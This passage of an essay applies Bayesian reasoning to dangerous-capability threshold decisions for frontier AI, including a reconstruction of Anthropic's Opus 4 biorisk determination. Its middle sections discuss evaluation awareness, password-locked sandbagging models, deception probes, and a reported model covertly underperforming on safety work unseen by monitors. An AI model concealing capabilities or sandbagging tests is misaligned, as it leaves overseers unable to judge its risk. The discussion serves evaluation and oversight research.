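The method can also handle uncertainty about the evidence. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) considers cases where assessors aren't sure which kinds of failure occurred in testing. They calculate their confidence under each possibility and use the lowest. For a prior based on GPT-5.6 Sol, that would mean starting from 270 hours and ignoring the 11.3-hour estimate, which would put almost any successor over the hypothetical 16-hour threshold.

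The main weakness of conservative inference here is that it applies caution twice, in the prior and again in the loss ratio. In the example with 30 failed attempts, suppose the developer believed that all rates above 5% were equally likely, and likewise all rates below 0.5%. Its posterior would be 0.08%, whereas the worst-case prior gives 2.7%. Applying a loss ratio of 36 to the worst-case figure is equivalent to applying about 1,200 to the developer's own. This may suit people who distrust the developer's judgment about everything except the stated 90%. Anyone who uses the method should calculate the equivalent ratio and ask whether they would defend it.

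### Keeping score

If a developer publishes its priors, others can eventually compare them with what happened. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Forecasters get the best average score by reporting the probabilities they actually believe.

Checking a developer's priors against outcomes is very slow for capability thresholds. Suppose a developer always gives a prior of 5% when the correct figure is 15%. It would take about 43 determinations, on average, to build up evidence of 20 to 1 against the developer's figure, and a company makes only a few a year. True capability also remains uncertain after most determinations, so there may be no agreed outcome to score the prior against.

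Before running an evaluation, a developer could publish a probability distribution for the score on every benchmark it plans to use, which might give dozens of forecasts per model to compare with the results. If scores repeatedly differed from the forecasts in the same direction, outsiders would have a good reason to adjust the developer's other priors. A developer could still forecast harmless benchmarks honestly and bias the one prior that affects a release.

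A METR employee has done something like this on the blog Planned Obsolescence. In January 2026, the writer forecast that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 60% chance of 15 to 40 hours. A month later, after Opus 4.6, the writer called this forecast much too conservative and guessed that the true figure would be over 100 hours, if anyone could measure it. METR's November result for GPT-6 Astra, about a work week, was near the top of the original range and well below the revised guess. The forecast covered only one quantity and the year was not over, but it looks as though the writer gave too much weight to a single noisy measurement. A robust mixture with a realistic measurement error would have moved less.

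### When the priors still disagree

Suppose reasonable people's prior odds range from $o_1$ to $o_2$. They will agree on the decision unless the test's likelihood ratio falls between

$$\frac{1}{L\,o_2} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1}{L\,o_1}$$

If two people use the 5% and 15% priors from the time-horizon table and a loss ratio of 10, they disagree about whether to declare the threshold crossed only when the likelihood ratio is between 0.57 and 1.9. Even a moderately informative test would lead them to the same decision. If their priors are 0.1% and 50%, they disagree whenever the likelihood ratio is between 0.1 and 100, and both results of the invented test fall in that range.

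In that case, the evidence and the losses don't determine a decision, and someone has to choose a rule for disagreement. If the developer declares whenever any prior in the set would require it, the most worried person decides, and adding people to the panel can only make the rule stricter. If it declares only when every prior would require it, the least worried person decides, and that will often be the developer. Averaging the priors gives everyone some influence. The 5% and 15% priors average 10%, just above the 9.1% cutoff, so the developer would declare unless a test lowered the probability below that. But someone still has to choose whose priors to average, and should do so before anyone knows how the choice would affect the decision.

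## Updating on test results

The likelihood ratios so far came from an invented test. To get real ones, a developer has to run its test on models whose capability it already knows. A positive control is a model known to have the dangerous capability, and a negative control is one known to lack it. If the test succeeds in drawing out the capability with probability $q_1$ on the first and $q_0$ on the second, then

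$$\text{ratio for a success} = \frac{q_1}{q_0} \qquad \text{ratio for a failure} = \frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}$$

Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build positive controls, but almost none report how often their tests detect the capability in them. Without that rate, nobody can tell how much a clean result should lower the probability that a model has crossed the threshold. The rate for negative controls is even harder to estimate, because the developer needs a model that is below the threshold but otherwise resembles the one it is testing.

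### Testing the test

Multiple-choice exams show why the negative control matters. Suppose a model with the relevant knowledge answers 90% of four-option questions correctly. If a model without it guesses at random, a correct answer has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.25, or 3.6. With 100 options, the ratio would be 90. But a model without the knowledge may rule out implausible options or have seen leaked answers in training. If it gets 60% right, the ratio is only 1.5, whatever the number of options. *Phantom Evidence* (2026), a paper on how generative AI produces false positives in science, therefore recommends measuring how often the right answer appears under a negative control and reporting that rate instead of the nominal number of options.

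Small control samples also limit the ratio. Suppose a red-team campaign succeeds in 9 of 10 runs on the positive control and 1 of 10 on the negative control. The observed rates give a ratio of 0.1/0.9, or 1/9, for a failure, but ten runs leave both rates uncertain. With a uniform prior on each rate, the predicted failure rates are 2/12 and 10/12, and the ratio is 1/5. Even if every run succeeded on the positive control and failed on the negative control, the ratio would be 1/11, not zero.

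This correction accounts for chance variation in the runs but not for differences between the two controls and the new model. A hundred more runs on the same controls wouldn't account for those differences either.

### What a clean result is worth

Kaur's preprint, from the research group of the security company APIsec, mostly compares harm rates, meaning how often a model produces harmful output when prompted. The table gives the likelihood ratio for the more dangerous of two possible rates. Kaur's campaign rates are illustrative, not measured.

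| Result | Rates compared | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| No harmful output in 520 prompts | 0.1% and 0.05% | 0.77 |
| One harmful output in 520 prompts | 0.1% and 0.05% | 1.54 |
| No harmful output in 520 prompts | 1% and 0.5% | 0.07 |
| One harmful output in 520 prompts | 1% and 0.5% | 0.15 |
| One failed campaign | 90% and 10% | 0.11 |
| One failed campaign | 90% and 85% | 0.67 |

The first ratio, $(0.999/0.9995)^{520}$, would lower a 20% prior only to 16%, and changing the odds tenfold would take 4,602 clean prompts. When harm is more common, the same 520 prompts are strong evidence. At these higher rates, even a result of one harmful output in 520 favours the safer model, because the more dangerous one should have produced about five.

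If an attack campaign succeeds on 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, its failure is as strong evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts at the lowest harm rates in the table. The strength of this evidence depends on the gap between the two rates. Five failures of a campaign that succeeds on 90% of dangerous models and 85% of safe ones are weaker evidence than one failure of the first campaign. A developer that reports only how often its attacks succeed on dangerous models leaves out the success rate on safe models, which readers need to calculate the likelihood ratio.

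It is easy to overcount the trials. An expert who tries a hundred prompts, adapting each to the last answer, has run one campaign and not a hundred tests. Benchmarks have a milder version of the problem, since their writers often produce many variants of one prompt. With 25 variants in each family and a correlation of 0.1 between their results, 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153. The first ratio in the table then weakens from 0.77 to about 0.93. (Kaur describes this adjustment as a rough approximation.)

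A harm rate also differs from a capability, because a model trained to refuse could give 520 harmless answers and still be able to help someone who gets round the refusals. Kaur accepts this, and estimates that if the question is whether a model could ever produce the harmful output, a benchmark run with no harmful answers has a likelihood ratio close to 1, however long the benchmark is. A harmful output that testers can reproduce has a ratio of up to 100 if their procedure has a 1% false-positive rate. The table's campaign rows are therefore a better guide for a capability threshold than its prompt rows, which mostly show what to avoid.

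### Narrow crossings are easier to miss

A single value of $q_1$ treats every dangerous model as equally easy to catch. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, instead let the chance of detection grow as a model moves further beyond the threshold. They arrange tests by the level of danger each can reveal and give every level $u$ a sensitivity $r(u)$. The chance of missing a crossing when the threshold is $t$ and true capability is $\theta$ is

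$$\exp\left(-\int_t^{\theta} r(u)\,du\right)$$

In their illustration, danger runs from 0 to 10 and the threshold is at 5. One set of tests is four times as sensitive as the other. When a model reaches 10, there is nearly a 10% chance that the weaker set has missed the crossing. If the developer has built few tests for levels above 6, the chance of a miss rises to about 40% for the weaker set and 10% for the stronger one. If the threshold is also in that range, each set has more than an 80% chance of missing it.

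The 10% figure implies a sensitivity of about 0.5 per unit for the weaker set. Bova and colleagues assume that tests never give false positives, so the likelihood ratio of a negative result equals the chance of a miss, which is 0.61 for a model one unit over the threshold and 0.08 for a model five units over. A developer that calibrates its test on a positive control far above the threshold would therefore get a ratio that is much too low for a model that might be slightly above it, and would trust a negative result too much.

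The developer doesn't know how far over the threshold the new model might be, so it should average the likelihood ratio over the possibilities. If a model that has crossed is equally likely to be anywhere from zero to five units over, the average is 0.37, and a clear result lowers a 20% prior to 8.4%. A clear result also lowers the expected size of a crossing, if there is one, from 2.5 units to 1.6. If the loss from a missed crossing is proportional to its size, the clear result cuts the expected loss from not declaring by 74%, although it cuts the probability of a crossing by only 58%.

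These sensitivities are made up. Bova and colleagues looked at published evaluations by METR and Apollo Research, another evaluation group, and found it difficult to infer real sensitivities from them. Assuming no false positives also makes any flag conclusive, and no developer should believe that about its own tests.

### When a model doesn't show what it can do

A positive control is useful only if the new model would show its capability as readily as the control did. Sometimes the new model doesn't, because testers used poor prompts or tools. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, cites METR work in which better elicitation changed the results on some agentic tasks much more than a newer version of the model did. Putting more effort into elicitation can reduce this error, and the controls will reveal some of it if testers put the same effort into the controls as into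 the new model.

Deliberate concealment is harder to deal with. Take the campaign that succeeds on 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. With a 20% prior, one failure lowers the probability of a crossing to 2.7%. Now suppose there is a 30% chance that a model that has crossed would conceal its ability and that the campaign never succeeds on a concealing model. If $c$ is the chance of concealment, the ratio for a failure becomes

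$$\frac{c + (1-c)(1-q_1)}{1-q_0} = \frac{0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.1}{0.9} = 0.41$$

and the probability of a crossing is 9.3%. At a loss ratio of 10 the cutoff is 9.1%, so the developer should declare the threshold crossed even though the campaign failed.

That narrow margin depends on the concealing model never triggering a false positive. A model that imitated a harmless one perfectly would trigger a false positive 10% of the time, as a harmless model does. The probability would then be 8.6%, and the developer should not declare the threshold crossed.

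The natural response is to run more campaigns. This works well when failures are independent, but a model that conceals its ability in one campaign will probably do so in the next:

| Assumption | 1 failed campaign | 2 failed campaigns | 5 failed campaigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| No concealment | 2.7% | 0.3% | 0.0004% |
| 30% conceal and imitate a harmless model | 8.6% | 7.2% | 7.0% |
| 30% conceal and never set off a false positive | 9.3% | 8.7% | 11.3% |

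In the middle row, repeated failures rule out dangerous models that don't conceal but not those that do, so the likelihood ratio can never fall below 0.3, the chance of concealment. In the last row, the probability eventually rises. A harmless model would have a 41% chance of setting off at least one false positive in five campaigns, so a clean record starts to look suspicious. That effect would disappear if the false positives came from a fixed quirk of the model rather than from chance.

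Kaur reaches a similar conclusion using information theory. If a model adopts one strategy whenever it infers that someone is testing it, all the results depend on that strategy, so together they can't carry more information about the model than the strategy does.

At a loss ratio of 36, a developer with a 20% prior can clear a model only if the likelihood ratio is below 0.11. If models that conceal a capability can imitate harmless ones, the developer must first show that the chance of concealment is below 11%, which more test campaigns of the same kind can't do.

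**Estimating the chance of concealment.** Nobody has a good estimate of $c$. How often models notice that they are being tested is at best a rough guide. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared six models' behaviour on a safety test with their behaviour in similar real coding sessions. The models' reasoning mentioned a test in 57–84% of test runs and 5–24% of real ones.

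But a model can notice a test without hiding an ability. On the test, which measured whether they respected warnings, all six models scored 10 to 37 percentage points lower than in real use, so they looked less safe than they were. The gap seems to come from what they thought the test was for. They succeeded in 61% of attempts when they correctly inferred its purpose, and in 23% when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. Awareness of being tested could also bias a capability test in either direction, and those percentages can't be used as the value of $c$.

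Developers also look for concealment directly. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic had a model review 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests for signs of refusal or deliberate underperformance. thezvi points out in *Claude Opus 4.6* that this works only if Opus 4.6 at least sometimes admits what it is doing in its visible reasoning. Finding no admissions in 1,000 transcripts would put the rate of visible concealment below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence, but would set no limit on the rate of silent concealment.

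In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that a later model, GPT-6 Astra, completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme when a coding task was framed as safety research, and about 16% when a matching task was framed as capabilities work. In most of the sessions where researchers first noticed the problem, the model's reasoning contained no obvious decision to hold back, and OpenAI's monitors didn't flag it. An OpenAI researcher said there was no evidence that this was strategic, and suggested that the model might have found the tasks dubious without wanting to refuse. The motive doesn't change the likelihood ratio. A model that does worse on work that looks dangerous will score too low on the tests used to decide whether it has crossed a capability threshold.

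In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) built positive controls for concealment by training models to underperform unless the prompt contained a password. They mixed these with harmless models and asked a separate team to tell them apart. The team could read transcripts, try other prompts and examine the models' internal activity, but it misclassified most of the models. The harmless models often looked suspicious, and one of the concealing models looked harmless.

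Training worked better, and a concealing model performed at its full ability after the researchers trained it on a single correct demonstration of the task. The same training sometimes improved harmless models too, which made it an unreliable way to catch concealment. This matters much less for a capability threshold, because a developer wants to know what the model can do, not whether it was hiding anything. If training on one demonstration improves a harmless model's score, the first score was too low.

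If such training cut the chance of concealment from 30% to 3%, a failed campaign would leave a 3.4% probability that the threshold has been crossed, instead of 9.3%. The 3% is a guess, because Taylor and colleagues tested too few models to estimate detection rates. They also warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform without having been trained to. Even so, training before testing looks like a much better use of money than a sixth campaign.

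The sequence of scores might also show whether a model is underperforming on purpose. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025) proposes a statistical test for a model that tries to score well while staying below the total score at which testers would shut it down. Such a model should produce a different sequence of scores from one that lacks the ability. The test needs only those scores, but it relies on the model behaving as the theory assumes.

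### Combining tests that share a weakness

The simplest way for a developer to combine the results of many tests is to multiply their likelihood ratios. This is correct only if the results are independent once we know whether the model has crossed the threshold. Otherwise the developer counts some of the evidence more than once.

Suppose 90% of models that have crossed the threshold pass a certain test, and 30% of those that haven't. A fail then has a likelihood ratio of 1/7. Two fails on independent tests would have a ratio of 1/49 and would lower a 20% prior to 0.5%. If the second test is largely a rewording of the first, so that it repeats the first result 80% of the time and is independent otherwise, the ratio for two fails is about 1/8 and the posterior is 3.0%. At a loss ratio of 36, where the cutoff is 2.7%, the developer should declare the threshold crossed, but would wrongly clear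 the model if it multiplied the ratios as though the tests were independent.

A better approach is to estimate a hidden ability that explains all the results. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, describe several ways to do this, most of them from educational testing. In item response theory, the probability that a model with ability $\theta$ answers a question correctly is

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a\theta-b)}}$$

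where $b$ is the question's difficulty and $a$ is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. Take $a = 1$ and compare a model of ability 2 with one of ability 0. On an easy question with a difficulty of −2, a correct answer multiplies the odds in favour of the stronger model by only 1.1, but a wrong answer divides them by 6.6. On a hard question with a difficulty of 3, a correct answer multiplies the odds by 5.7, and a wrong one divides them by only 1.3. Easy questions are therefore good for ruling a capability out and hard ones for ruling it in, as in the first section, and the formula allows a developer to use both in one estimate.

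Other statistical models split ability into separate skills. The strictest version assumes that answering a question takes every skill on a list, but allows for an AI that has them all to slip and one that lacks some to guess correctly. This suits a dangerous project with several necessary steps better than an average score does, because excellent results on four steps can't make up for being unable to do the fifth.

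The choice of statistical model changes the conclusions drawn from test results. Jo and Wilson tested seven open-weight AI models on eight tasks. One AI model had the same accuracy on two tasks but a lower estimated ability on one of them, because that task's questions were easier. Two skill-based methods also disagreed about social reasoning. Under the first, only a lack of social reasoning could account for poor movie recommendations. The second also allowed for a lack of world knowledge, so the AI models' social reasoning scores were much higher for the same answers. A developer could similarly attribute failed laboratory plans to weak biology or to clumsy use of software, and the difference matters because a determined user could fix the software problem.

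All these methods assume that errors are independent once ability is known. Jo and Wilson argue that this assumption fails systematically for AI systems because their answers shift with phrasing, settings and context, and because the same few people usually write a benchmark's questions. They suggest testing several phrasings of each question and treating the results as one cluster. This helps with phrasing effects but not with concealed ability.

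A Bayesian network can include concealment as one of its variables. The network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with a table for each variable giving its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) recommends such networks for combining benchmarks, red-teaming and other evidence about cyber risk, and illustrates the approach with phishing.

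A small invented network shows how one works. A model either has or hasn't crossed the threshold, and 30% of those that have crossed conceal their ability by imitating a harmless model. The developer runs the campaign from before and an automated set of tasks, which 80% of openly dangerous models pass and 20% of harmless ones. It also uses a probe, a program that reads a model's internal activity for signs of deception. The probe goes off for 60% of concealing models and 10% of others. Starting from a 20% prior:

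| Evidence | Probability of a crossing |
|---|---|
| Campaign and tasks both clear, ignoring concealment | 0.7% |
| Campaign and tasks both clear, with concealment in the network | 7.4% |
| The same, and the probe stays silent | 3.7% |
| The same, but the probe goes off | 31% |

The probe measures nothing about biology or hacking, but its result changes the probability of a crossing more than another failed campaign would, because it changes how far the developer can trust the other two results. In the auditing game of Taylor and colleagues, though, odd habits unrelated to concealment, such as using double negatives, also set off the probes. If the false-alarm rate were as high as the detection rate, the probability would stay at 7.4% whatever the probe showed.

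Every probability table in a Bayesian network needs numbers, and someone has to guess the ones nobody has measured. But a developer that simply multiplies likelihood ratios is also using a network, in which the chance of concealment is zero and test results are independent given the model's capability. Drawing the network makes it easier for an auditor to ask why an arrow is missing.

### A laboratory trial with novices

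Some trials measure how much a model helps people, which removes some of the guesswork about whether test scores carry over to real work. These trials are rare, especially for weapons, where law and ethics limit what researchers can try. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that it is unclear whether current chemical and biological evaluations underestimate or overestimate the risk.

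The best evidence on novices is the trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), whose results virologists failed to predict. The 153 novices had up to 39 four-hour sessions to work on five laboratory tasks. Everyone had the internet, and about half also had the leading models of mid-2025 with the safety classifiers turned off. Only four of the 77 people with AI finished the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

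So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and its result therefore doesn't show that the models gave no help. Because of this, the researchers ran a Bayesian analysis of all five tasks together. It estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

Suppose a developer had defined its threshold as doubling a novice's chance of success on such a task. If the uncertainty is roughly lognormal, that interval implies a standard deviation of 0.32 on the log scale and about a 13% probability that the true uplift is above 2. The same approximation gives an 85% probability of any positive effect, close to the 85.5% that the researchers report. At a loss ratio of 10, the cutoff is 9.1%, so the developer should declare the threshold crossed even though the trial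 found no significant effect, but it should not at a loss ratio of 5, where the cutoff is 17%.

The 13% is already a posterior, so a developer updating its own prior needs the likelihood ratio instead. If the analysis used a nearly flat prior on the log scale, the pooled result is 0.9 times as probable if AI doubles success as if AI has no effect, and about 0.1 times as probable if AI triples it. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect but almost no evidence about a doubling.

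The results on the core tasks alone are less favourable to AI. If we give the success rate without AI a uniform prior, the counts of four and five are only a quarter as probable under a doubling as under no effect. A 20% prior probability of a doubling then falls to 6%, compared with 18% using the pooled ratio. At a loss ratio of 10, a developer would declare the threshold crossed using the pooled ratio but not using the core tasks alone. The core-task analysis concerns finishing three tasks in a row, while the pooled analysis concerns succeeding at a typical task. The researchers registered the core-task outcome before the trial and chose the pooled analysis afterwards. A developer should specify in advance which kind of success its threshold refers to.

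The trial also contains an example of dependent evidence. People with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 monitored steps. If each step were an independent coin toss, they would lead at 21 or more steps by chance about once in 180,000 trials. But the same people went through the steps in order, and nobody could reach the fourth without passing the third, so an early lead tends to persist. The researchers' model, which treats progress as an ordered sequence, gives a probability between 81% and 96% that AI helped on each of the four tasks. Those probabilities also come from the same 153 people, so a developer can't multiply them together either.

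These estimates apply to beginners using models from mid-2025. The participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image to a model. A threshold defined by what a capable and determined user could do requires a higher estimate, and Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable worst-case estimate. Newer models probably help more. If progress since mid-2025 has multiplied the uplift by 1.3, with a standard error of 0.3 on the log scale, the probability that the uplift is now above 2 is about 41%.

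## A worked determination: Claude Opus 4 in 2025

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the stricter ASL-3 safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had crossed its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It released Claude Sonnet 4 at the same time with the ordinary ASL-2 protections. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) contains enough numbers to rework both decisions as Bayesian ones. The company published no such calculation, so the probabilities and loss ratios below are a reconstruction.

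The most useful numbers come from an uplift trial, which compares what people achieve with and without a model. Groups of 8–10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a version of Claude without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

| Group | Average score | Uplift over control |
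|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 times |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 times |

Anthropic's analysis of the threat suggested that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep risk acceptable and that 5 or more would create significant additional risk. Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 both scored below 2.8. The company concluded that Sonnet 4 did not meet the bar for ASL-3, but that Opus 4 was close enough that it might.

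### From the scores to a probability

Treat an uplift above 2.8 as a crossing. Suppose that ± means the standard deviation of individual scores, which Anthropic doesn't say, and that each group had nine people. The standard error of each average is then a third of its standard deviation, and the standard error of Opus 4's uplift $U$ on the log scale is roughly

$$\sqrt{\left(\frac{13/3}{25}\right)^2+\left(\frac{13/3}{63}\right)^2} = 0.187$$

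With a flat prior on log uplift and a normal approximation, the probability of a crossing is

$$P(U>2.8) = 1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln 2.8-\ln 2.53}{0.187}\right) = 29\%$$

The same calculation gives 0.5% for Sonnet 4.

Under the cutoff of 1/(1+L), a developer should add the safeguards to Opus 4 if its loss ratio is above 2.4 and leave them off Sonnet 4 if the ratio is below about 200. Any ratio between those numbers justifies both decisions. The middle estimate for biological weapons in the section on losses was 36, well inside that range, though several of the estimate's inputs were invented.

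Uncertainty in the control group's average accounts for 86% of the variance in Opus 4's log uplift. That average is the smallest number in the calculation, so an error of a few points changes the ratio a lot. If the true average were 22.5% instead of 25%, a score of 63% would be an uplift of exactly 2.8.

A conventional significance test would not have separated Opus 4 from Sonnet 4, because both results were significant. Opus 4's group beat the control group by 6.2 standard errors and Sonnet 4's by 3.0. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) counts uplift as material only if it is both statistically significant and large enough to matter. The two determinations differ because of the size of the uplift, and whether that size is large enough depends on the threshold someone chooses.

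*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends choosing a sample large enough to detect the smallest uplift that would be a safety concern, and gives a fivefold uplift as an example. With nine people per group, Anthropic's trial was easily large enough to distinguish a fivefold uplift from none, but too small to distinguish a 2.53-fold uplift from a 2.8-fold one.

### Checking the approximation

Using logarithms simplifies the calculation but can distort the result. A simulation can avoid them by repeatedly drawing a true average for each group and counting how often the model group's average is more than 2.8 times the control group's. If the averages are normally distributed, this happens in 29% of draws for Opus 4, as before, but in 1.4% for Sonnet 4. The standard deviation is also uncertain with only nine scores. Drawing from Student's t-distribution to account for this gives 30% for Opus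 4 and 2.9% for Sonnet 4.

Sonnet 4's figure rises almost sixfold because it depends on an unlikely event. A score of 42% is an uplift of 2.8 only if the control group's true average is 15%, ten points below what the trial found. That average is 2.9 standard errors away on the log scale but only 2.3 on the ordinary scale, and the t-distribution makes such distant values even more likely. The upper limit on the loss ratio falls from about 200 to 34. At a ratio of 36 the cutoff is 2.7%, so the developer should have protected Sonnet 4 as well, though only by a narrow margin.

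Probabilities of a few percent or less therefore depend more on the assumed shape of the distribution than on the model. In some trials, even the averages are unreliable. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a comparison between two models in which 17 of the 20 participants scored zero, so one good plan could substantially change a group's average. If ± is a standard deviation, Anthropic's control group can't have looked like that, because a group in which most people scored zero could not average 25% with a standard deviation of only 13 points.

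### Changing one assumption at a time

Each row of the next table changes one assumption from the first calculation and keeps the rest, including the logarithms, except in the simulation row.

| Assumption changed | Opus 4 above the line | Sonnet 4 above the line | Loss ratios that fit both decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 0.5% | 2.4 to 195 |
| Eight people per group | 30% | 0.8% | 2.3 to 130 |
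| Simulation with uncertain spreads | 30% | 2.9% | 2.3 to 34 |
| Prior centred on Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13% | 0.15% | 6.8 to 680 |
| ± is a 95% margin of error | 36% | 4.6% | 1.8 to 21 |
| ± is a standard error | 43% | 20% | 1.3 to 4.1 |
| Released Sonnet 4 gives 20% more uplift | 29% | 5% | 2.4 to 18 |
| Real uplift differs from the trial's | 42% | 18% | 1.4 to 4.7 |
| Scores on the older rubric's scale | 88% | 17% | 0.14 to 4.7 |
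| Line at 5 instead of 2.8 | 0.01% | almost 0 | above 7,700 |

The prior in the fourth row is centred on 1.53, the uplift of Anthropic's previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on the rubric used for Opus 4. Its standard deviation is 0.4 on the log scale. This prior is probably too low, because it leaves out the expected gain from a new generation. It implies only a 6.5% chance that the next model would exceed 2.8, whereas Anthropic wrote when it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet that there was "a substantial probability" that its next model would need ASL-3 safeguards. If "substantial" meant 30%, a prior of the same width would be centred on an uplift of 2.3, and the probability that Opus 4 is above the line would be 24% after the trial.

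Reading ± as a standard error raises both probabilities sharply, but the older trial makes that reading hard to believe. In that trial, one group using Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 50% ± 21%. If 21 points were a standard error and the group had nine people, individual scores would have a standard deviation of 63 points, but the maximum possible on a scale from 0 to 100 is about 53.

It is harder to dismiss the possibility that ± means a 95% margin of error. Elsewhere in the Opus 4 card, Anthropic reports that the model responded harmlessly to 98.43% ± 0.30% of prohibited requests. The ± can't mean standard deviation there, because individual yes-or-no results with that average have a standard deviation of about 12 points. Anthropic may have used the symbol differently for the trial, and a definition would have settled the question. Treating ± as a 95% margin of error makes little difference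 to Opus 4 but raises Sonnet 4's probability from 0.5% to 4.6%.

The participants in the Sonnet 4 group used an earlier version of the model, which Anthropic says was probably less capable than the released one. Anthropic did not expect further testing to change its determination. If the released version gives 20% more uplift, which is a guess, the table shows that the probability of a crossing rises to 5%. A developer with a loss ratio above 18 should then have protected Sonnet 4.

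**The gap between a plan and an attack.** Anthropic says it isn't sure how uplift on an evaluation translates into real uplift, and that its best estimates depend on a probabilistic model, which it doesn't publish. The eighth row assumes that the trial is right on average but that real uplift varies around its result with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log scale. This changes the probabilities almost as much as reading ± as a standard error does, and adding participants to the trial would not reduce this uncertainty. If real uplift also tended to be 30% lower than the trial suggested, the probabilities would be 20% for Opus 4 and 6% for Sonnet 4.

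Anthropic originally reported an uplift of about 2.1 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Deloitte later updated its rubric, and the same model's uplift became 1.53, but the lines at 2.8 and 5 did not change. If the new rubric reduced Opus 4's uplift in the same proportion, the old one would have given it about 3.5, so the update could have moved the model from above the 2.8 line to below it. Nobody outside the company can check this, and Opus 4's plans might have scored much the same under both rubrics.

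The position of the line matters most, and choosing a higher one could reverse the decision however well the other inputs are estimated. In the first eight rows, Opus 4's probability of having crossed the line is between 13% and 43%, so any loss ratio above 7 supports the stronger safeguards. With the line at 5, the ratio would have to be above 7,700. The simulation with uncertain spreads gives a probability of 1.1% and lowers the required ratio to about 90, which is still far more than 2.4.

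Before the Claude 3.7 Sonnet trial, the company had also registered an absolute threshold: an average score of 80% in the group with the model would be a sign of ASL-3 capability. With a control average of 25%, that is an uplift of 3.2, not much above 2.8. But Opus 4's chance of exceeding 80% is about 0.2%, even allowing for the small sample, because an absolute score doesn't depend on the control group. The 80% threshold does not appear in the threshold paragraph for the Opus 4 trial.

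A developer could let the loss grow between uplifts of 2.8 and 5 instead of choosing one as the threshold. Suppose that safeguards prevent no harm at an uplift of 2.8, harm worth $H$ at 5 or more, and a proportionate amount in between. Averaged over Opus 4's possible uplifts, the harm prevented would be about 5% of $H$, so safeguards would be worthwhile if $H$ were more than 21 times their cost. For Sonnet 4, $H$ would have to be roughly 2,400 times their cost. The decisions for the two models still differ, but a change in uplift from 2.79 to 2.81 barely affects the harm prevented.

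### What the ratio measures

A few weeks after the release, Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, examined eight developers' biological evaluations. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, asked whether an uplift of 5 from a baseline of 25% would require a score of 125%. If scores stop at 100%, the highest possible uplift in this trial was 4, so no model could have reached the upper line, however dangerous it was. Ho and Berg also note that Anthropic didn't publish the rubric or the range of scores. Some secrecy about weapons is reasonable, but they doubt that it explains omissions like the range.

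Anthropic also stated the upper line as a "raw uplift" of 0.8. Ho and Berg guess that this means the difference between the two scores divided by the higher one, which fits because a fivefold uplift would then equal 0.8. But with a control score of 25%, even a perfect score gives a raw uplift of only 0.75, whether it is defined this way or as the plain difference.

This is partly because Anthropic derived the lines for "real-world" uplift trials, which would also test laboratory skill, access to materials and persistence. It then applied similar lines to the written trial to be conservative. This is cautious if a model helps people more with writing plans than with carrying them out.

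However, averages on a rubric can also understate uplift. If a project has five independent steps that must all succeed, and a model raises someone's chance at each step from 25% to 63%, each step becomes 2.5 times as likely to succeed but the whole project becomes about 100 times as likely. With Sonnet 4's 42% at each step, the project would be about 13 times as likely to succeed. Real steps aren't independent and the rubric may not measure chances of success, so neither 100 nor 13 is an estimate for these models. But the example shows that an uplift of 2.8 in average marks is very different from an uplift of 2.8 in successful attacks.

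The uplift in complete success can't be calculated in this trial because every participant's plan contained at least one critical failure, with or without a model. A sceptic could say that Opus 4 helped people write better plans that still wouldn't work. A worried reader could reply that a determined group would have more than two days to find its mistakes.

Anyone would probably struggle to settle on a better line with public evidence. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to derive common thresholds for several developers from expected harm. They produced an illustrative calculation for cyberattacks, but found the evidence for biology too thin to support a number.

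### The other evidence

Anthropic did not decide on the trial alone. It ran about ten biological evaluations, and five of the other results bear on whether Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 needed ASL-3 safeguards:

| Evidence | Company's line | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First long virology task | Below 50% rules out, above 80% rules in | 83% | 55% |
| Second long virology task | Same | 72% | 64% |
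| Virology troubleshooting exam | Expert average of 22% | Above | Above |
| Specialist knowledge questions | Better than experts on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
| Conversations with biosecurity experts | None | Substantially more risk in some areas | Some improvement |

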